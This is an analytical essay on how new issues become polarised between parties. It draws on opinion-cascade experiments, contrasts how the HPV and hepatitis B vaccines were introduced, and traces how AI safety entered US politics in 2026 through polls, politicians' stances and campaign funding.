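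The researchers then found that the alignment of the first ten people to respond to a statement correlated with that of everyone after them at r = 0.67. The result was almost the same when they left out the first 100 respondents instead of the first ten. A statement's alignment in the worlds without influence correlated with its alignment in the influenced worlds at only r = 0.18.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that can be predicted linearly from the other. The first ten answers therefore account for about 45% of the variation in later alignment (0.67² ≈ 0.45), and the statement's own appeal to each party for about 3% (0.18² ≈ 0.03). The 3% may be too low, because later in the same paper Macy and colleagues give r = 0.43 for what looks like the same comparison. Since 0.43² is about 0.18, the reported 0.18 may already be squared. The second share would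 then be 18%, which is still well below 45%.

The 45% also reflects more than luck. The first ten people had their own political leanings, so their answers depended partly on the content of the statement. Most of them could already see a colour on the screen, so their answers were also influenced by the beginning of the cascade.

### The game version

In the second experiment, 2,310 people each considered 15 of the same 20 statements. Before giving an opinion, they chose the most plausible explanation for their party's position and then predicted which party would be more likely to agree. They could win $100 for a correct set of predictions, which the researchers expected would make them pay more attention to earlier answers.

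It had the opposite effect. In 38% of their predictions, people went against the trend they had just seen, and they then tended to give opinions that matched those predictions. The researchers think that being asked for an explanation made people consider the statement itself. The parties still divided, and still took different sides in different worlds, but the outcome was easier to predict from the statement's content. Alignment without influence now correlated with alignment with influence at r = 0.69, compared with r = 0.42 for the first ten answers. The statement's own appeal accounted for about 48% of the variation and the early answers for about 18%, roughly the reverse of the survey.

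The two versions used identical statements, so how much early movers matter depends partly on whether people are thinking about the proposal or about who supports it, not just on the issue.

### When existing opinions win

If a statement already appeals much more to one party, a chance lead for the other will not last. In the invented example, if every Democrat had been firmly for the statement and every Republican firmly against it, the order in which people answered would have made no difference. Macy and colleagues accept this and say that religious and ideological commitments obviously shape opinion on subjects such as reproductive rights.

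The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argued that mistaken early leads usually correct themselves even without such strong commitments. In one of his tests, thousands of people chose between pairs of options, such as two works of art, after seeing how many others had chosen each. He gave the less-liked option a false head start of about 110 votes to 10, but the better-liked option recovered in every case.

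In *The marginal majority effect* (2026), Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, including van de Rijt, explain why the two sets of results differ. Suppose that when two options are equally popular, 45% of people choose A and 55% choose B, a difference in appeal of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that when A moves from just behind to just ahead, its share of new choices rises by 20 points, from 35% to 55%. This jump is the marginal majority effect. Once A is ahead, more than half of newcomers choose it, so it can stay ahead even though people like it less than B. If only 35% had chosen A at equal popularity, the same jump would take its share from 25% to 45%, and A would lose a narrow lead.

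In general, the less appealing option can keep its lead if M is larger than d. With M = 0.20 and d = 0.10, the formula gives at least a 13% chance of this. In data from three experiments, including the political survey, the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world for 28 of the 29 questions that met the condition, but for only 5 of the 26 that did not. On 19 of the political survey's 20 statements, the party naturally less inclined to agree ended up more in favour in at least one world. This is a new analysis of old answers, so it supports the explanation but does not replicate the experiment.

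The survey's design made such reversals easier, because participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much. A lead of one point looked the same as a lead of 50. Macy and colleagues defend this as realistic, because people generally have a better idea of which party supports a policy than of the exact percentages. They found no sign of the worlds converging by the end of the experiment, though they could not rule out convergence over a longer period.

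### From the experiment to real politics

During the experiment, participants did not talk to one another, read the news or see a campaign. Macy and colleagues think this made influence weaker than it is in life, where people face pressure from friends and hear the same message repeatedly. They also point out that surveys encourage people to answer independently, and that bored participants may click without reading. Other features made influence stronger. Coloured text and buttons drew attention to party, each question began with a reminder of the participant's own party, and the statements had unusually few earlier associations, although the researchers could not find any that were completely free of them.

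Experiments with more realistic material suggest that a single signal from a party often has little effect. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) tested 70 news articles about political proposals on 12,177 Americans, with and without information about where the parties stood. The party information had mostly modest effects on opinion, perhaps partly because news stories also describe the policy. In two large experiments reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy info* (2026), information about a policy weakened the influence of party signals, but getting people to think harder did not. An advocate who wants voters to judge a proposal on its merits should therefore explain what is in it, not just ask them to keep an open mind.

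Modest effects can still matter in a cascade, as the rise from 51% to 62% in the survey shows. A party's signals can also turn people against a policy. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that a party's support for a policy made its own voters more favourable and its opponents' voters less so. Similarly, Ma and Miles (2025) found that people liked an invented trade agreement significantly less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. These results make it more plausible that Democratic politicians helped to put Republicans off climate policy, as Merkley and Stecula argue.

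The evidence that discussion softens such divisions is not very encouraging. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,983 Americans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican. When the chatbot posed as an opponent who agreed with them, or an ally who disagreed, the gap in how warmly they felt towards the two parties narrowed. Their positions on the issue did not change, and most of the effects had gone a month later. The participants had chosen issues they already cared about, so conversation may have more effect when an issue is new.

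Outside the laboratory, the first people to take a position are often politicians and commentators whom millions already follow, and seldom a random sample. Macy and colleagues give the example of President Nixon, who sharply changed opinion among ordinary Republicans when he introduced wage and price controls in 1971. A technical safety community may publish the first research on a danger, but most voters may first hear about it from someone else.

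The experiments therefore support only the claim that early public positions can affect which party takes up an unfamiliar issue. They do not test a community's internal norms, because the participants had no forum, moderators, shared purpose or rules about what they could discuss. A rule against political argument on LessWrong might keep its members on good terms without affecting what senators say about AI.

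### AI as a new issue

A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that AI was "not a polarized issue" among American adults in the autumn of 2025. But opinions on how to respond to the technology already follow people's wider political preferences, according to PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. A poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) found that views of AI companies have also diverged since 2024.

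Voters may take some of their views on AI from party leaders. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than other voters to want AI systems moderated for safety and bias, which matches what politicians in those parties say. This is a correlation, and people who favour such moderation may have chosen those parties for related reasons. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether a partisan reputation makes an AI system less persuasive. They had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party made it 28% less persuasive. So people can come to see an AI system itself as partisan, although the experiment did not measure opinions about regulating AI.

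Early lawmaking on AI gives a better idea of how open the issue was. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied laws from three states. About 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed more over the method, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so the exact percentages may not hold for state legislators in general.

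The votes varied with the kind of law. In 2019 an Idaho Republican proposed a bill on the software that courts use to judge whether defendants are safe to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, supporters dropped the requirement and asked only for transparency, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, a bill on discrimination in insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. A year later the same legislature restricted facial recognition, with support from some of the Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill.

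Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI bills attract support from both parties more easily when they present a new problem, such as software that nobody can inspect, than when they revive an old dispute about race. In the experiments' terms, a bill's wording can change its appeal to each party before anyone has taken a public position. But the Colorado bills differed in more than wording. Six academics gave evidence for the restrictions on facial recognition, while the insurance hearings had no academic witnesses and pitted insurers against civil rights and consumer groups, so it is unclear from the votes how much of the difference was due to wording.

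## How the way an issue is introduced changes the response: two vaccines

Two vaccines introduced in the US make a closer comparison than Colorado's two AI bills. Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) are both viruses that can spread through sex and cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV mainly in the cervix. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended routine vaccination against each. States around the country then required the hepatitis B vaccine for school with little argument, but proposals to require the HPV vaccine started political fights in dozens of legislatures.

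In *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, Kahan and Landrum (2017) argue that the fight over the HPV vaccine was avoidable and that it was caused by how the manufacturer introduced the vaccine. If they are right, this finding is more hopeful than the role of chance in early party positions, because people can choose how to introduce a vaccine.

### How the HPV vaccine reached state legislatures

Cervical cancer kills about 3,000 American women a year. In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Gardasil, Merck's HPV vaccine, through a fast-track process for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer was the only disease that qualified, so the approval covered only women and girls. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended the vaccine for girls aged 11 and 12, because it does not protect people who have already been exposed to the virus.

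The public therefore first heard of Gardasil as an injection against a sexually transmitted disease, for young girls only. Newspapers and magazines asked whether it would encourage promiscuity, and The Village Voice ran an article called "The Slut Shot". Kahan and Landrum think this coverage offended both religious conservatives, who valued abstinence, and liberals, who disliked the shaming of girls.

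Merck then paid for a national campaign to persuade state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion, did the lobbying. Merck also donated to the re-election campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with the religious right. In February 2007 Perry made Texas the first state with such a requirement by ordering that girls have the vaccine before enrolling. Reporters soon discovered Merck's donations to Perry and its funding of Women in Government. Merck stopped lobbying that month, and the Texas legislature overturned the order before any girl had been vaccinated under it.

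Dozens of states considered a requirement in those years, but only Virginia adopted one, after Merck had agreed to open a Gardasil factory there. The District of Columbia also adopted one, and both places allowed broad exemptions. New Mexico's legislature passed a requirement, but the governor vetoed it. By 2013, only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the course, according to *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013).

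Merck was in a hurry because GlaxoSmithKline was preparing a competing HPV vaccine, Cervarix, and Merck wanted to dominate the market first. Kahan argues that without the fast track, the FDA would have approved both vaccines for both sexes about three years later.

### The quieter route of hepatitis B

Legislators seldom vote on individual vaccines. Most states long ago gave public health officials the job of updating the list of vaccines that schools require. Connecticut's health commissioner, for example, must by law base the state's standard on schedules from a CDC advisory committee and two medical associations. Interest groups have little influence over such decisions and little reason to publicise them.

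The hepatitis B vaccine took this route. Kahan and Landrum believe most parents first heard of it from their child's doctor. Parents choose a doctor they trust, often one who shares their outlook, and doctors of every outlook recommended the vaccine. While legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine, more than 90% of Americans aged 13 and 14 had received the hepatitis B vaccine.

Kahan and Landrum make the two cases look more alike than they were. They write that the FDA approved the hepatitis B vaccine in the late 1990s, only a few years before Gardasil. But the first hepatitis B vaccine became available in the 1980s, as Levin-Scherz (2026) notes in *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*. Fierce Pharma's *CDC's ACIP votes to change longstanding hepatitis B vaccine guidance for newborns* dates the CDC's recommendation for babies to 1991, about 15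 years before Gardasil was introduced.

The earlier date also changes the meaning of the 90% figure. Children who were 13 or 14 in 2006 were born in the early 1990s, mostly after the CDC had begun recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for babies. Many of them had probably received it long before adolescence, so the figure doesn't show that nine in ten parents had agreed to vaccinate an 11-year-old against a sexually transmitted disease. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to child at birth, so a doctor could recommend the vaccine without mentioning sex.

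### Identity-protective reasoning

Kahan and Landrum's explanation depends on identity-protective reasoning, which means judging evidence so as to stay in line with one's social group. A parent's opinion about a national vaccination policy will almost never change the policy, but it may well affect what friends, relatives and fellow churchgoers think of the parent. If an opinion has become a sign of loyalty, people therefore have more to lose by disagreeing with their group than by being wrong. Most scientific questions never take on this meaning, and on those, people of all outlooks tend to accept what experts tell them.

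Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, tested this on 1,538 American adults in 2007. They first used a questionnaire to place each person on two scales, one from hierarchical (favouring traditional roles and ranks) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (wanting people left to look after themselves) to communitarian. They expected hierarchical individualists to be the most suspicious of the vaccine, because requiring it seemed both to condone teenage sex and to interfere with parents. They expected egalitarian communitarians to be the most favourable.

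All participants read that some public health experts supported vaccinating all girls and others opposed it. One group of 254 gave their opinions immediately. Another 252 first read two unattributed arguments of similar length. The argument in favour was that the vaccine was safe and protected against the strains that cause 70% of cervical cancers. The argument against was that cervical cancer was rare, that the vaccine might have unknown side effects, and that girls would take more risks if they felt protected.

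The remaining 1,032 people read the same arguments, but each argument came with a photograph of an invented expert and a list of his books. The researchers had designed four experts, one for each combination of values, and checked beforehand that people attributed the intended values to them. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, and another a book on raising children without sexual stereotypes. All four were white men, so that race and sex would not affect the comparison. The researchers assigned experts to arguments at random.

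The table gives estimated scores from 1 to 4, where a higher score means a person saw more risk and less benefit in the vaccine.

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no named source | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each argument from the kind of expert one would expect | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
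| The same experts with their arguments swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Two experts equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Balanced information more than tripled the gap, because people gave more weight to whichever argument suited their values. It also made both groups more worried about the vaccine, raising the average score across all participants from 2.31 to 2.81. An advocate who stages a balanced debate may therefore lose support in both groups.

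The gap also depended heavily on the experts' apparent values. It was 0.83 when a conservative-looking expert attacked the vaccine and a progressive-looking one defended it. When the experts swapped arguments, with the wording unchanged, the gap fell to 0.16, which was not statistically significant.

Kahan and colleagues advise against artificially recruiting spokespeople from the side that distrusts a community, although this finding seems to suggest doing so. People who suspect manipulation will conclude that the case is weak. Their example is Perry, whose order commentators had taken as a sign that conservative opposition was fading, until they learned that Merck had given him money. Kahan and colleagues prefer to look for people of varied values who sincerely hold each position. That corresponds to the last row of the table, where the gap was smaller than in the expected pairing but far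 from zero.

The scores in the table are predictions for typical members of each group, and individuals varied widely around them. In the groups without named experts, the researchers' full statistical model explained only 17% of the variation in people's scores. The groups with named experts and the groups without them took part four months apart, so comparisons between the two sets are less reliable than comparisons within either set.

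More importantly for the hepatitis B comparison, nobody in the experiment heard that experts agreed, and even the group that read no arguments had been told that public health experts were divided. The swapped arguments show that people will listen to an expert who shares their values, so they would plausibly listen to their own doctor. But the experiment did not test what happens when every doctor gives the same advice.

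The Cultural Cognition Project's *HPV Vaccine*, a summary from Kahan's research group, describes the controversy as "foreseeable and foreseen". Some public health writers did warn about the campaign in 2006. Kahan and Landrum go further and write that the experiments took place while there was still time to change course, but the 2010 study collected its data in April and August 2007, after Merck had given up lobbying. Kahan is more convincing when he points out that neither the FDA nor the CDC had anyone whose job was to consider such warnings.

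### What politicised coverage does to readers

Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues (2010), in *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, found in an online experiment that telling Americans that HPV vaccine requirements were controversial made them less willing to support the requirements. Such conflict can also be hard to end. Wesleyan University's *Fowler on the Effects of Politicization of Vaccines in the Media* describes research which found that once journalists had begun to report political conflict over the HPV vaccine, later stories kept doing so even as coverage declined.

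Ten years later, some of the same researchers got a different result. *Effects of politicized media coverage* (Fowler, Nagler and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment from summer 2020 with 3,012 Americans. Each person read a news article about new official advice on either the HPV vaccine or wearing masks against Covid-19. Some read a plain version, while others read one that added a heated debate and, in some cases, doubts about the science or criticism from a politician.

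The politicised articles left people more irritated and more confused. For masks, average irritation rose from 2.2 to 2.7 on a five-point scale. The effects were smaller for the HPV vaccine, and it made no clear difference whether the article stressed controversy, scientific doubt or politics. But support for requiring masks or the vaccine did not change significantly. By 2020 many Americans had already made up their minds on both, which may be why one more article had little effect on their support. The vaccine articles also didn't mention a party, so they left out the signal that probably matters most to partisans.

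Fowler and colleagues gave some people a warning before the article, saying that politicians and others try to make health advice seem more controversial than it is. Psychologists call this inoculation, because a weak dose of a bad argument is supposed to build resistance to a stronger one. The warnings did not significantly reduce confusion about the HPV vaccine or masks. However, the article in which a politician criticised the HPV advice had also made people less sure whether childhood vaccines in general were good for children, and a warning reduced average confusion on this point from 3.4 to 3.1 on a seven-point scale. The warnings also tended to make people more irritated and distressed, significantly so for masks.

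This is weak support for advance warnings. The researchers call the experiment a pilot, and with so many comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance. A community that expects attacks could test a warning on a small audience first, but it shouldn't count on warnings to undo the effects of a political fight.

### Whether the introduction caused the conflict

Kahan and Landrum have only two cases, and neither can be repeated under different conditions. Between 1991 and 2006, American politics and news media changed in many ways that could have made any new vaccine more contentious. Merck also did several unusual things at once. It sought approval for girls only, went to legislatures, hired a group that conservatives distrusted, and donated to a governor who then did what it wanted. Even if the introduction caused the conflict, this history doesn't show which of those choices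 was responsible.

The difference in vaccination rates also reflects factors other than public opinion. Schools required the hepatitis B vaccine but not the HPV vaccine, and a requirement raises coverage even among indifferent parents. The HPV figures come from only seven years after approval, when the hepatitis B programme had been running for more than two decades.

However, there is some evidence of what would have happened without the campaign. Groups representing the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval if states didn't make it compulsory. Rhode Island showed in 2015 that a state could add the HPV vaccine to its school requirements through the usual administrative process, but it did so nine years after the vaccine's approval, and one small state is a poor guide to the other 49.

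An experiment with news stories about the Zika virus gives better evidence that presentation can divide people, because everyone read about the same disease at the same time. Zika can cause severe birth defects, and in early 2016 Americans had not divided over it politically. In *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* (2017), Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues gave 2,400 American adults one of three news stories containing the same health information. One story was only about public health, another blamed climate change for the spread of the virus, and the third blamed illegal immigration.

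Egalitarian communitarians were much more worried about Zika than hierarchical individualists when the story blamed climate change, but less worried when it blamed immigration. The two groups already differed by 0.45 standard deviations in the public health story, and the climate story widened the gap to about 0.75. The stories also affected people's factual beliefs, most strongly among those who scored highest on a test of scientific reasoning. A technical community can't assume that its more educated listeners won't be misled by a partisan presentation.

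The experiment measured reactions to one article immediately after people read it, so it can't show how long those reactions lasted. Still, it makes Kahan and Landrum's main claim more believable. The way the HPV vaccine was introduced probably made the conflict over it considerably worse, though a compulsory vaccine for 11-year-old girls would likely have met some opposition anyway.

### Hepatitis B since 2025

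For about 30 years the hepatitis B vaccine was the clear success in this comparison. In 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an opponent of vaccines, replaced the members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. On 5 December the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a dose at birth for every baby, according to the CDC's *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025). If a mother had tested negative for the virus, the parents and their doctor would decide on her baby's vaccination. The CDC then adopted the change.

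In March 2026 a federal judge suspended Kennedy's appointments and everything the new members had voted for, which restored the earlier recommendation. The judge thought the appointments had probably broken a law on federal advisory committees, according to *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (American College of Physicians, 2026), a statement from the medical societies that brought the case. The government appealed, and at a hearing on 6 October its lawyer argued that the order had left the committee unable to meet, as Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*.

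Parents had begun to change their behaviour before the vote. Masters (2026), in *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*, discusses her team's study of 1.3 million American babies. In 2022, 79.8% of newborns had the vaccine within a day of birth, but by June 2026 only 65.6% did. The decline began in July 2023, more than two years before the committee's decision, and by 2026 rates had also fallen among babies whose mothers were known to be infected. Some of the babies who weren't vaccinated within a day will have had their first dose later, so the figures don't mean that a third of children remain unprotected. Masters attributes the fall to growing vaccine hesitancy and to confusion about conflicting advice.

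Covid-19 probably contributed. *Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have "spilled over" to other, unrelated vaccines* compares surveys from before and after the pandemic. Liberals became more favourable to older vaccines, such as those for measles and chickenpox, while conservatives became less so, although the vaccines themselves had not changed. A vaccine can evidently be drawn into a conflict over a different one, even if officials introduced it quietly.

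The quiet introduction protected the hepatitis B vaccine for a long time, but not permanently. That protection was still very valuable. Fierce Pharma reports that infections among adolescents have fallen by 99% since 1991. The administrative route also had a weakness that nobody had much reason to notice while it worked. Because a small appointed committee made the decisions, one hostile official could replace its members without persuading a legislature. States such as Connecticut, which base their own standards partly on that committee's advice, were exposed to the same change. The public's long acceptance of the vaccine did not prevent the new policy, but a law about how officials must choose advisers stopped it, at least temporarily.

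### Whether the public was entitled to a debate

There is also a democratic objection to the administrative route. Requiring a vaccine for school takes a decision away from parents, and a parent who objects may reasonably want elected representatives to decide openly whether to require it. Some members of Kennedy's committee said that vaccinating a low-risk baby should be an individual right, according to Scientific American's *CDC Formally Drops Guidance for Universal Hepatitis B Shots at Birth*. Infection Control Today (2025) reports that the committee's vice chair spoke of the need to weigh public health against personal autonomy and parental authority. Someone can reject these members' doubts about the vaccine's safety, which dozens of studies contradict, and still think they raised a proper political question.

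Defenders can reply that legislatures chose to delegate these decisions and can take them back, and that the HPV debate was a poor example of democracy because a company with a product to sell had secretly paid for much of it. These are fair points, but neither shows that experts should decide when the state may compel people. Medical training helps doctors judge whether a vaccine is safe and how well it works, but it gives them no special authority over how much freedom parents should have. If a body limits itself to safety questions, someone else still has to decide that.

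Kahan and colleagues don't want to leave everything to experts either. In the 2010 study, they reject the view that the public is too irrational to discuss risk and argue for debates in which people with varied values appear on both sides. This is somewhat at odds with Kahan's later praise for officials working "outside the political realm". One can accept both positions if officials decide whether to approve and recommend a vaccine, and elected representatives decide whether to make it compulsory.

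Merck could have respected that division in 2006 with little harm to public health by dropping its campaign for school requirements. Private insurance and public programmes for uninsured children would still have paid for the vaccine, and doctors could have offered it at once. States could have debated whether to require it later, after parents had some experience of it. Waiting for approval for both sexes, by contrast, would have left girls without the vaccine for up to three years, and some would have caught the virus in that time.

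## How AI safety entered party politics

AI safety became a campaign issue in the United States in 2026, but voters, politicians and donors divided over it to different degrees. Republican and Democratic voters gave similar answers to several poll questions about the danger of AI. Their leaders disagreed much more. President Trump opposed slowing AI development, while leading Democrats called for urgent action. The largest donors backed candidates in both parties, but most of the winning candidates who had help from safety groups were Democrats.

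### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Some of the best early figures come from surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16.

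Among the officials, Democrats and Republicans had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of a wide range of policies, including stronger antitrust rules, audits of hiring software and higher corporate taxes. Some of these were Democratic policies long before anyone proposed them as a response to AI, which can make addressing a technical danger look like one party's cause.

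The narrowing gap shows that the more sceptical party can move towards regulation as a technology becomes more familiar. Moving was easy for these officials, though, because most did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and no president had yet told Republicans that regulation would hand the technology to China.

### What voters thought in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans were uneasy about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of adults held that view, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent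 safety standards for AI companies. However, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac pointed out that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Americans also wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

Most of Trump's voters did not share his enthusiasm for deregulation. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported in May that only 13% of them wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted it to impose strict rules or set broad principles.

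The gap between the parties depended heavily on what pollsters asked. The table draws on *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters; a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, described in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026); YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026); and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026).

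| Opinion | Date (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation | September | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| Would stop building AI on seeing signs that it could destroy humanity | September | 66% | 55% | 11 | Wilkins |
| AI will have a negative effect on household utility costs | February–March | 45% | 29% | 16 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
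| The risks of AI are very serious | September | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | September | 4% | 40% | 36 | *Trump and AI* |

These gaps are smaller than the 54- to 62-point gaps Gallup found on climate change in the same year. The smallest is on a choice that requires no sacrifice from respondents, and "safety" can mean anything from preventing fraud to preventing extinction. The gap is much wider when people are asked whether the risks are very serious. In 2022 and 2023, local officials mostly agreed about AI's effects and disagreed about policy, but by 2026 voters also differed in how strongly they felt about the danger.

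The largest gap in the table mainly measures opinions of Trump, but even on that question not all Republicans sided with him. In the same survey, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved of it and 42% were not sure. Many Republican voters evidently had not yet heard or accepted that opposing AI regulation was part of supporting Trump.

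Answers also changed when questions raised competition with China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Ortutay and Sanders' figures suggest that China is not a leading worry in its own right, since slightly fewer than half of Americans called competing with it highly important. The competition becomes important when a question presents falling behind as a consequence of making AI safer, as opponents of a slowdown also do.

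Wilkins concludes from the poll's hypothetical question about stopping that a pro-AI presidential candidate would be "crushed" by an anti-AI one. The poll can't support that conclusion, because respondents were asked to imagine that they had already seen signs of catastrophe. Real voters would first have to agree that such signs existed, and they would be choosing between candidates who differed on much else.

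Neither party had won the public's trust on the issue. In April, voters told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would handle AI better, by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error. In July, 51% chose neither party when Pew Research Center (2026) offered that option. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small advantage in a September New York Times/Siena poll. These three polls can't establish a trend because their wording differed, but they do rule out a large and stable lead for either party.

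### A survey experiment in seven countries

Political ideology may matter less for AI than for older issues. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

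People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The other two features had effects about a quarter as large. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety. Being on the left or right made no clear difference to which proposals people preferred, and it did not predict how strongly they supported regulating AI in general.

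This finding compares left and right across seven countries combined, not American parties. Only 2,012 participants, or 14%, were American. If left and right differed by 7 points in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the pooled difference would be about 1 point. The survey also took place nine months before the dispute of September 2026. It shows that wanting safe AI need not be a left-wing position, but it can't show whether American Republicans and Democrats are moving apart on the issue.

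### The politicians take positions in September 2026

By mid-September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were calling for a slower race to build more powerful AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes how politicians responded. Speaking in Ireland on 13 September, Trump attributed the new safety warnings to "a lot of negative forces" raising things that would not happen, and added, "Whoever wins AI wins."

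Trump's allies in the technology industry suspected that the leading companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, told the companies to slow themselves down if they were worried, without using the government to restrain everyone else. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, repeated this argument and rejected an emergency moratorium. Sacks's suggestion is a reasonable test of how much the companies would sacrifice for their beliefs, but it does not solve the problem they describe, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

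Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but not on a remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pause advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego preferred a bipartisan committee with the power to demand evidence, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to submit its models to federal safety reviews. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, called a meeting to discuss what to do.

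Basu calls the division between Trump and the Democrats "staggering", but he also describes several Republicans on the Democrats' side of it. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that development must slow down. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's existential risk. Senator John Thune was working with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, on a bill requiring companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. Even Johnson was open to some action and wanted a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies.

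The president was firmly on one side while his party was still divided. His position matters more than any other Republican's because he can veto a bill and many voters take their cue from him. Unlike in the political fights over ozone and climate change at a similar stage, the companies that faced AI regulation were asking for restraint early on, and much of the organised opposition came from investors and from politicians who wanted the United States to win.

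### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Two opposing networks of super PACs focused on AI in the 2026 elections. Super PACs are US campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light AI regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. In September, after Brockman had helped pay for this campaign against strict regulation, OpenAI's leaders publicly supported a slower AI race. In October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics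 was clearly not working.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave a related nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February (WYSU, 2026) and a total of $40 million by November, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend this money on elections. But voters and opponents may not notice the restriction, and a nonprofit with other donors can spend more of their money on politics once Anthropic has paid for its other work.

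Two newer groups were more confrontational. Guardrails Alliance, whose funders include employees of AI companies and unions of teachers and professors, tried to make the industry's support a liability for candidates. Ahead of the election, it attacked both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). Tomorrow Together, run by Democratic campaigners, attacked only Republicans.

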